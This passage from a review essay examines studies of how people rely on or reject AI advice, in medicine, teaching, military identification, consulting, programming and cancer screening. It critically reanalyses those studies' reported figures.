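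The recruiters who did worse with a better tool may have been acting sensibly. In the earlier example, a $10 check that catches 80 percent of errors pays only while the AI is right less than 97.5 percent of the time. If the AI is right 97 percent of the time, a sensible person checks everything, and six errors per thousand cases get through. If it improves to 98 percent, she stops checking, and 20 get through. The time she saves is worth more than the extra errors cost, but anyone who measured only her accuracy would conclude that the better AI had made her worse.

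The recruiters may have reduced their effort more than the AI's quality justified. An employer who cares more about the quality of hires than about recruiters' time would object either way. The students tested by Jones and colleagues likewise deferred more to an assistant they knew had always been right.

### When professionals reject good advice

Planted errors can show only whether people follow wrong advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) also examined whether they reject correct advice, using about 15,000 decisions from four medical experiments. In each experiment, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was wrong in 20 to 30 percent of cases. The paper reports 330 clinicians, but its four samples add up to 314.

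Since a clinician may have agreed with the AI all along, the researchers counted what happened when the two disagreed at first. The automation-bias ratio compares how often clinicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The self-anchoring ratio compares how often they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they accepted the correction. Both are technically ratios of odds but can be read roughly as ratios of counts, so a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

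| Experiment | Final answer matched AI | Switched to AI's answer | Automation-bias ratio | Self-anchoring ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All four | 79% | 7% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI in 79 percent of cases but changed their minds to do so in only 7 percent. Overall, they abandoned about one right answer for every five they kept, and they rejected about two needed corrections for every one they accepted. The radiologists who read knee scans hardly ever followed bad advice, but they rejected about seven useful corrections for every one they accepted. The overall row mostly reflects endoscopy, which supplied about 12,000 of the decisions. The X-ray experiment, where clinicians were most willing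 to learn from the AI, had only seven participants and 12 images.

Campagner and colleagues add two measures of influence. One, the influence index, is the rise in agreement with the AI after people see its advice, adjusted for chance. It was 0.27 for the X-rays and about zero for the knee scans. Because the index measures persuasion, it would rise just as much if the AI's advice led everyone to the same mistake.

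The second measure, appropriate influence, compares how often clinicians used the advice appropriately with how often they would have by chance. For the knee scans it was −0.59, because the researchers judged that the radiologists used the AI appropriately in 28 percent of cases, when chance would have given about 55 percent. That seems too harsh, because a radiologist who agrees with the AI on the right answer gets credit only if her confidence goes up. One who was already certain of a correct diagnosis therefore counts as having used the AI badly.

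The paper seems to overestimate the benefit of AI support. It states that radiologists avoid one error for every 19 knee scans they read with it. But they changed 6 percent of their diagnoses, and the changes for the better exceeded those for the worse by only 18 percent of all changes. That is a net gain of about one correct diagnosis in every 90 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a formula that scales the improvement by how much radiologists differ from one another, not from a count of errors.

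The radiologists' reluctance resembles that of the national security professionals who gave little weight to advice from anyone, but not all clinicians share it. Two recent dermatology experiments measured how often people rejected correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, and got very different results. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), professionals whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10 percent of the time on average. When their first answer was right, they resisted wrong advice 85 percent of the time, but misleading advice still lowered their accuracy from 51 to 44 percent.

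Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a more even balance between accepting corrections and resisting wrong advice among 46 physicians. When their first answer was wrong, the physicians accepted a correction 64 percent of the time, and when it was right, they resisted wrong advice 65 percent of the time. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsidering alone may explain part of the gain.

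Their system, CORA, showed passages from guidelines and a medical textbook alongside its answer, and the physicians judged whether each passage supported it. When they thought at least one did, they accepted 77 percent of the corrections they needed, compared with 34 percent when they thought none did. But when the advice was wrong and they had started with the right answer, they kept that answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a passage supported the advice, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support.

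Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers had convincing passages. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the common safeguard of checking citations. The physicians read the cited passages, as careful readers should, but CORA had selected them, so they were not independent evidence. A passage can be accurate and discuss the right disease without showing that the answer is correct.

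### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

When an AI is more accurate than the clinician, rejecting too much of its advice can make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a person with a 90 percent accurate AI was right only 82 percent of the time. Researchers saw signs of this with older models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a chatbot with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself.

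*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes a trial with a more structured approach, in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore shows that the AI helped the clinicians, but not that clinicians using the AI did better or worse than the AI alone. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues were also no more accurate than their AI alone.

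Emanuel and three co-authors drew a stronger conclusion in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it is likely to make care worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone was better than the person and raised it when the person alone was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Vinod Khosla, a co-author, has investments in OpenAI and other AI companies.

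The essay acknowledges that most of this evidence comes from simulated cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly notes that most randomized trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. An AI that diagnoses these cases better than a doctor may not do so when a patient forgets to mention a symptom. Doctors may also contribute a good deal when they see patients in person, even if they add nothing on written cases.

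Some clinicians don't consult AI even when they have access to it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomized study in which 101 physicians managed cases with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Both groups with access to AI did better than the group with conventional resources, although some of the physicians in them never used it. Within those two groups, physicians who used AI scored higher than those who didn't, but they chose whether to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

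The benefit of AI advice also depends on what the researchers count as an error. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians followed clinical guidelines 50.5 percent of the time unaided and 70.0 percent after reviewing an AI's recommendations. They mostly used the AI to add tests and treatments they had left out, and they made very few harmful changes. But the scoring penalized omissions more heavily than extra tests and referrals, so an AI that suggests many tests will score well even if some patients would be better off without them.

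## Experiments that vary both who advises and whether the advice is right

To test most directly whether algorithm appreciation leads people into error, researchers can give some people right advice and others wrong advice, and tell half of each group that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a person. Among those given wrong advice, comparing the two halves shows whether people miss more errors when they think the advice came from an AI.

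If the AI label makes people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, algorithm appreciation becomes over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. If the label increases acceptance of correct advice only, people are telling good advice from bad and the label does no harm.

Even in the first case, the label may improve results overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the AI could correct the person in 270 cases and mislead her in 70. If the label "AI" raised her rate of switching from 60 to 70 percent in both kinds of case, she would gain 27 right answers and lose seven by missing more of the AI's errors. If the AI were only as accurate as she is, the gains and losses would cancel out.

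### Teachers and a wrong grade

In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 1,339 teachers in Greece each looked at a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the 5 too harsh. The others saw only one, which made the fair grade 2 and the 5 too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked what grade the work deserved.

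The table shows how far, on average, teachers' own grades were from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Grade shown | Fair grade | Error, colleague label | Error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

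The paper's headline result is a 22 percent larger error under the AI label when the grade was too harsh. The label lowered the student's grade by an adjusted 0.302 points out of ten, which is 22 percent of the 1.386-point error under the colleague label. This does not mean that 22 percent fewer teachers corrected the grade. The plain averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14 percent. The larger figure comes from adjusting for such things as the teacher's subject, county and experience, and the data are consistent with both.

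When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. It may still have had an effect, because the confidence interval includes one as large as when the grade was too harsh. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

However, teachers who saw a lenient grade ended up almost two points off, no matter who had supposedly given it. Perhaps many were reluctant to give anyone a 2. The AI label made teachers worse at correcting harsh grades, but they still corrected those more fully than lenient ones.

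The label most affected humanities teachers (0.53 points), those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). Among science teachers, older teachers and those with less education or technological confidence, the effect was small and could have been zero. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these estimates overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The results are still evidence against the assumption that people comfortable with technology are the best at catching its mistakes.

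It is less clear why teachers deferred to harsh AI grades. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The paper supports this with an analysis of teachers' ratings of the grader, in which perceived ability accounts for 73 percent of the label's effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, although the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

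On a scale from −5 to +5, the participants' average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03. Like the students in Skitka's flight experiment, they could be sceptical of a system and still leave its errors uncorrected.

The experiment varied the source of the grade and the direction of its error, but every grade the teachers saw was wrong. It therefore can't show whether the AI label would also have made teachers more likely to accept a correct grade.

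### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* varied both who gave the advice and whether it was right. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten scenarios. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

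In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took part in an experiment in which the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

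Neither group changed their answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human. The cadets did switch nearly twice as often when the adviser's testing was described as extensive. But the comparison between AI and human advisers combines right and wrong advice, which the paper separates only for the AI. The experiment could have shown whether people followed an AI's wrong advice more often than an analyst's, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

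The analysis of AI advice used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These figures are about half the 18 and 8 percent given earlier because the earlier ones count only rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total. The researchers also counted the public as rejecting right advice in 45.1 percent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 percent. They concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms.

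The second conclusion is doubtful. The public's figures come from 1,592 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 702 people would have played. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. Participants had no reason to change their answers in these rounds, but the researchers apparently recorded keeping the answer as rejecting the AI. The same problem arises when researchers count agreement on a wrong answer as over-reliance.

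The cadets probably had more of these rounds, because they were better at the task. They correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If so, the cadets may have rejected fewer useful corrections than the public, a difference the similar percentages would not show.

The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, because the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish this because the cadets were also American, had chosen a military career, and took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar.

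### Does knowing more about AI help?

The 702 civilians came from a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The researchers scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz and questions about programming, use of AI, and how much they had heard about it. After seeing AI advice, people with the least background changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

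Horowitz and Kahn explain this curve with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how well they understand it. By their explanation, beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve itself doesn't show that, because a switching rate of 25 percent could mean that people accepted more corrections, followed more wrong advice, or both. Better evidence comes from an analysis of whether people who switched after AI advice moved to a right or a wrong answer. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from around 50 percent for those with the least background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This suggests that people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, but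 very few people were at the upper end of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on the two quiz questions.

The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and followed less wrong advice, but the curve may not explain this difference. Once the researchers controlled for group, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. In the teacher study, by contrast, the AI label affected technologically confident teachers most. These teachers might belong in the middle of the curve, where a little knowledge makes people overconfident, but nobody measured their knowledge of AI in a way that would test this.

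In the larger experiment, the preferred adviser also depended on how the adviser was described. People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. This preference is unlikely to reflect a fixed faith in machines, since one line of description reversed it. People may assume that even an unfinished AI is fairly good at recognizing aircraft, but that a trainee analyst is not.

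### Following an AI against one's own information

Sometimes people can't know at the time whether advice is right, but they still have evidence about it. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) described an experiment based on a trust game. One player decides whether to keep a sum of money or send all of it to a partner. Any money sent triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half.

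If the sum is $10, the partner receives $30 and may return $15. Sending the money gains $5 if the partner is fair and loses $10 if not, so it makes money on average only when the chance of a fair partner is above two in three. Players could see how the partner had behaved before, which gave them some basis for judging that chance. In one round, they also received advice that they believed came from either an expert or an AI, based on that record.

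Suppose a partner has kept the money in four rounds out of five, and the adviser recommends sending money again. Schreck and colleagues treat following such advice as a sign of over-reliance. They planned to identify advice that went against people's intuitions by asking players what they thought and by looking at the choices of a control group that received no advice. This measure is close to the definition of automation bias because it is based on the evidence people had, not on how the round turned out.

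*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it, following it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and also had undesirable effects on others. In the $10 game, for example, if an AI wrongly advises a player not to trust a fair partner and the player follows the advice, the player loses the chance to gain $5 and the partner loses $15.

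An objection is that the players may have thought the AI could detect something in the partner's record that they could not. They received its advice only once, so nothing in the game had shown that it was better than they were. But people bring expectations from using AI elsewhere, and an experiment can't easily separate excessive trust from a reasonable expectation that turns out not to apply.

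The result may also depend on details of the game. In a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) tested a simplified version on 71 people, mostly young women studying psychology. They followed advice about equally often whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from another participant. This is weak evidence against the original finding because the sample was small and the procedure differed in several ways, but a larger replication would be useful.

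### When the source made little difference

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. For each person, the researchers randomly attributed all the predictions either to an AI or to humans. Participants didn't know how often the predictions were wrong.

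People agreed with right advice far more often than with wrong advice, and the researchers concluded that people had used the advice strategically. But people would have agreed with right advice more often even if they had ignored it, because most of their own judgments were right. The study had no group without advice, so the researchers took their baseline from an earlier study, in which people were 67 percent accurate. A person with that accuracy who ignored the advice would agree with about 26.8 of the 40 right predictions and 13.2 of the 40 wrong ones.

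| Supposed source | Agreed with right advice (of 40) | Agreed with wrong advice (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, estimated | 26.8 | 13.2 |
| Humans | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| AI | 30.5 | 17.9 |

On this estimate, human advice added about 3.5 agreements whether it was right or wrong, while AI advice added 3.7 when it was right and 4.7 when it was wrong. People therefore seem to have followed bad advice at least as readily as good advice, which would explain why their overall accuracy was 66 percent, about the same as the baseline.

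People's accounts of their own behavior fit this reading. Those who said they always used the advice and those who said they ignored it both agreed with 29.6 of the 40 right predictions. But the first group agreed with 20.1 of the wrong predictions, compared with 14.0 for the second. People chose how much to use the advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The AI label itself added 1.2 agreements with wrong advice, or three in every 100 wrong predictions, which could easily be chance. The data are also compatible with a modest effect of about seven in 100. Pearson and colleagues found that among people given AI advice, those with fewer negative attitudes toward AI were worse at telling the faces apart. They found no such relationship among people given human advice. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so they may not be the cause.

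*Do as AI say* found a similar result with physicians, who diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that was written by human experts but sometimes labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Diagnoses were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it had, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice evidently did little to protect them from errors in it.

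*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports the opposite pattern, with physicians rating AI advice better than human advice. The experiment used only correct advice, so it can't show whether their higher opinion of AI advice would have made them miss more errors.

### How much of the problem is the label?

The crowd-counting experiments suggest that people can favor an algorithm and still notice when its advice is poor. In the third experiment, Bogert and colleagues found that people gave bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when they thought it came from a crowd, and about 0.14 less when they thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers' estimates imply that, even with this larger reduction, people gave the algorithm's bad advice slightly more weight than the crowd's.

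*Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* found a larger preference for algorithmic advice. People changed their answers 31 percent of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18 percent of the time after advice from other people. These rates combine advice of different quality, so we can't tell from them how many of the extra changes were mistakes.

These experiments show that an AI label can cause people to miss errors they would otherwise have corrected, but the label seems to have a smaller effect than the wrong advice itself. In the teacher study, participants left about 0.2 to 0.3 points more of a three-point error uncorrected when the advice was labeled as AI. In the face experiment, wrong advice from humans produced about three and a half extra mistakes per 40 faces, and the AI label probably added at most about one more. Klingbeil and colleagues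 found a clearer effect in a game where people predicted another person's behavior and had no correct answer to check against.

The difficulty of checking the advice doesn't explain why the results disagree. The label mattered for the teachers even though they had a list that nearly gave them the fair grade, but it made no detectable difference for the faces, which were hard to judge. The human adviser also varied, from a colleague to an analyst, an expert or a crowd. People may reasonably trust some of these more than others, so a label effect measured against one may not hold against the rest.

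AI advice may still be more dangerous than human advice in practice, even if the label effect is small. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed questions with either a real chatbot or another participant, and relied on the chatbot 83 percent of the time and the human 65 percent. The chatbot and the human also wrote different things, so the gap could reflect the chatbot's arguments more than its identity. Label experiments deliberately remove differences in what the advisers write. They also give everyone the same amount of advice, whereas in practice people can ask a chatbot questions they would never bother a colleague with, which gives them many more chances to follow a wrong answer.

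## Field studies and reported failures: time saved and errors missed

Researchers who measure a gain in speed in ordinary work may know little about the mistakes that accompanied it, because nobody has planted errors for them to track. To count the mistakes, they need correct answers to compare the work with, and these may not be available for years, if ever.

### Consultants with convincing wrong answers

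Dell'Acqua, who ran the recruiter experiment, later worked on a larger one with Boston Consulting Group. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the researchers randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

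About half of the participants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in up to 18 steps, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 92 percent of the steps, compared with 82 percent for those without it, and reached the last step about 25 percent sooner. Graders gave the GPT-4 group's answers an average of about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the other group. Shoe design specialists later regraded the work and found an even larger improvement, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on graders who knew little about shoes.

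The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply gave it the instructions and files. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed what the numbers meant.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting introduction |
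|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence grade, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The people who graded coherence did not know the correct answer and judged how clear, persuasive and well reasoned each recommendation was. Even among wrong recommendations, AI raised these grades by roughly one and a half points. The consultants given an introduction to prompting were wrong most often, although the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. A manager who saw only the time taken and the finished documents would have concluded that AI improved the work and that these consultants did best.

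Consultants who had the introduction saved 11.5 minutes each, but 24.5 more of every 100 gave a wrong recommendation. That is one extra wrong recommendation for every 47 minutes saved, or every 49 minutes for those with GPT-4 alone. A client who invested in the wrong brand would presumably lose much more than that time was worth.

Researchers chose this single task as a trap, so it can't show how often consultants meet such traps, and newer models might well solve it. The grading result seems more likely to last, because it depends on what a reader can see in a document. Real clients are also less able to detect a mistake than the graders' employers were, because a client who backs the wrong brand may never learn how the other one would have done.

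### Programmers who thought they were faster

It can be hard to tell even whether AI saves time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

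Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

The programmers had recorded how long they spent on every task, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't know how long it would have taken the other way. The office manager's saving was easier to see because her staff dropped a step, and she already knew how long that step took. When AI changes how people do the whole task, the time saved has to be estimated by comparison with how long the task would have taken without AI.

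These programmers took care with the AI's output. They accepted less than 44 percent of it, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and correcting the output, or about 11 minutes in the 119-minute example. Part of the slowdown therefore seems to come from checking a tool that often wasn't good enough. Bainbridge had described the same problem with operators who made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

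Another programmer usually reviewed the finished work, and the researchers counted the time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for. Quality looked similar with and without AI. But the study measured time, so a fault the reviewer missed would not have affected the result. The setting also favored working without AI, since the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the programmers knew them well.

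When the programmers could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, so an employer who counted lines would have recorded a gain even though the tasks took longer.

That is a reason for caution about a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of researchers there. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, which ran the 2025 trial, disagree with the conclusion.

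The slowdown in METR's first trial is a poor guide to newer tools. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 new recruits were 4 percent faster, and their interval also included a slowdown. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected to save substantial time.

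The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. One programmer did not submit tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers ran several agents at once and struggled to say how much time they had spent on any one task.

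As such experiments become harder to run, researchers may have to rely more on what people report. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates can both be accurate, since a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster but may have added little to the project.

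METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 result. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the results may reflect enthusiasts more than technical workers in general.

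### Hesitation, practice and approval without review

Advice can only save time if people follow it without thinking for as long as they would have anyway. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested this in a laboratory experiment that simulated a customer-service job. It had about 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

Snyder and colleagues asked participants to recommend jokes to simulated customers. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then chose the one they thought the customer would like best from eight others. Most participants could get an algorithm's suggestion with one click. Participants earned more if the customer liked the joke, and also if the customer did not have to wait long for it.

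In the busy version of the task, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, or 7.5 a minute. Someone who spent 12 seconds on each recommendation would serve only five a minute and have about a dozen customers waiting after five minutes. Each extra second of hesitation would then delay everyone in line.

*Algorithm Reliance* reports that people with a good algorithm made better recommendations than people with none, while people with a poor one did slightly worse. People with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the algorithm was good and the line was busy, even though working faster would have benefited them in every version. They evidently spent some of the time the advice could have saved deciding whether to follow it.

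Participants worked especially fast in the later rounds when the algorithm was good and the line was busy, as they increasingly defaulted to the suggestion. They had some basis for doing so, because the screen showed what they had earned from the last customer. Many jobs provide no such feedback, so people could speed up in the same way without learning whether the advice was good enough to rely on.

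People who use AI agents face a similar decision many times a day. An agent that writes code or manages files may ask for permission before each step, and the user can read the proposed step or approve it without reading it. With practice, users may learn which steps are risky, or they may tire of reading requests that are nearly always fine. METR asked the workers in its survey what permissions they gave their agents and how they reviewed the results, but has not published an analysis of those answers.

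Even a complete record of approvals would be hard to interpret. Approving a command within a second is careless if the command deletes files that have no backup, but sensible if it only lists files. To judge whether people approve too readily, researchers would also need to know what each step did, how often the steps were wrong, and whether anything later in the process would catch the mistakes. A programmer who stops reading individual steps but tests the finished program may be checking more effectively than before.

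### A trial that counted missed cancers

Researchers in Sweden measured both the work that AI saved and the errors that got through. Their MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI. In the AI group, software helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

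One radiologist with AI might miss cancers that two radiologists would have found. To test this, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

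| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. With AI, it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 percent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. The two groups had the same specificity, so the AI group did not find more cancers just by raising more false alarms.

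The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20 percent higher than the standard one. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not establish that AI reduced them. An 18 percent increase would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

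The saving in work was visible as soon as the radiologists had read the images, but the interval-cancer results did not appear until January 2026, about three years after the last women joined the trial in December 2022. An individual radiologist could not have judged the effect on missed cancers any sooner, because she would seldom learn that a woman she had cleared later became ill, and she could tell little from a few such cases about whether AI was to blame.

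The trial also does not settle whether finding more cancers helped the women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have made treatment easier or more effective, while others might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

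A good overall result can also hide new errors. The same review describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. The additional misses were omission errors. The test set contained far more AI mistakes than readers would normally see.

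This could fit with MASAI's result. Suppose radiologists working alone find 71 of every 100 cancers. An AI marks 85 of the 100, and with its help they find 90 percent of the marked cancers but only 39 percent of the rest. They would then find about 82, which is 11 more than they find alone, but they would miss about five that they would have found without the AI. Counting every missed cancer in a trial can show the net benefit but can't identify those five.

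### Skill after the AI is switched off

While people use the AI, it makes up for the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. Researchers can therefore detect that loss only if people sometimes work without the AI.

The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in a randomized trial of 685 patients, mostly by helping doctors find small adenomas.

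Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this software performed without it. They examined records from four Polish centers, covering 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before the centers introduced the software, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

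A patient would have had no way to notice a missed adenoma. They would have gone home with good news, and an adenoma that becomes cancerous may take years to do so. The misses show up in the detection rate only when someone adds up hundreds of procedures.

However, the design leaves other explanations open. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and they had no comparison centers that never used the software. Other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the kind of patient. After the software was introduced, doctors used it in some procedures, so the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier ones. The decline was similar after a statistical adjustment for known differences, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

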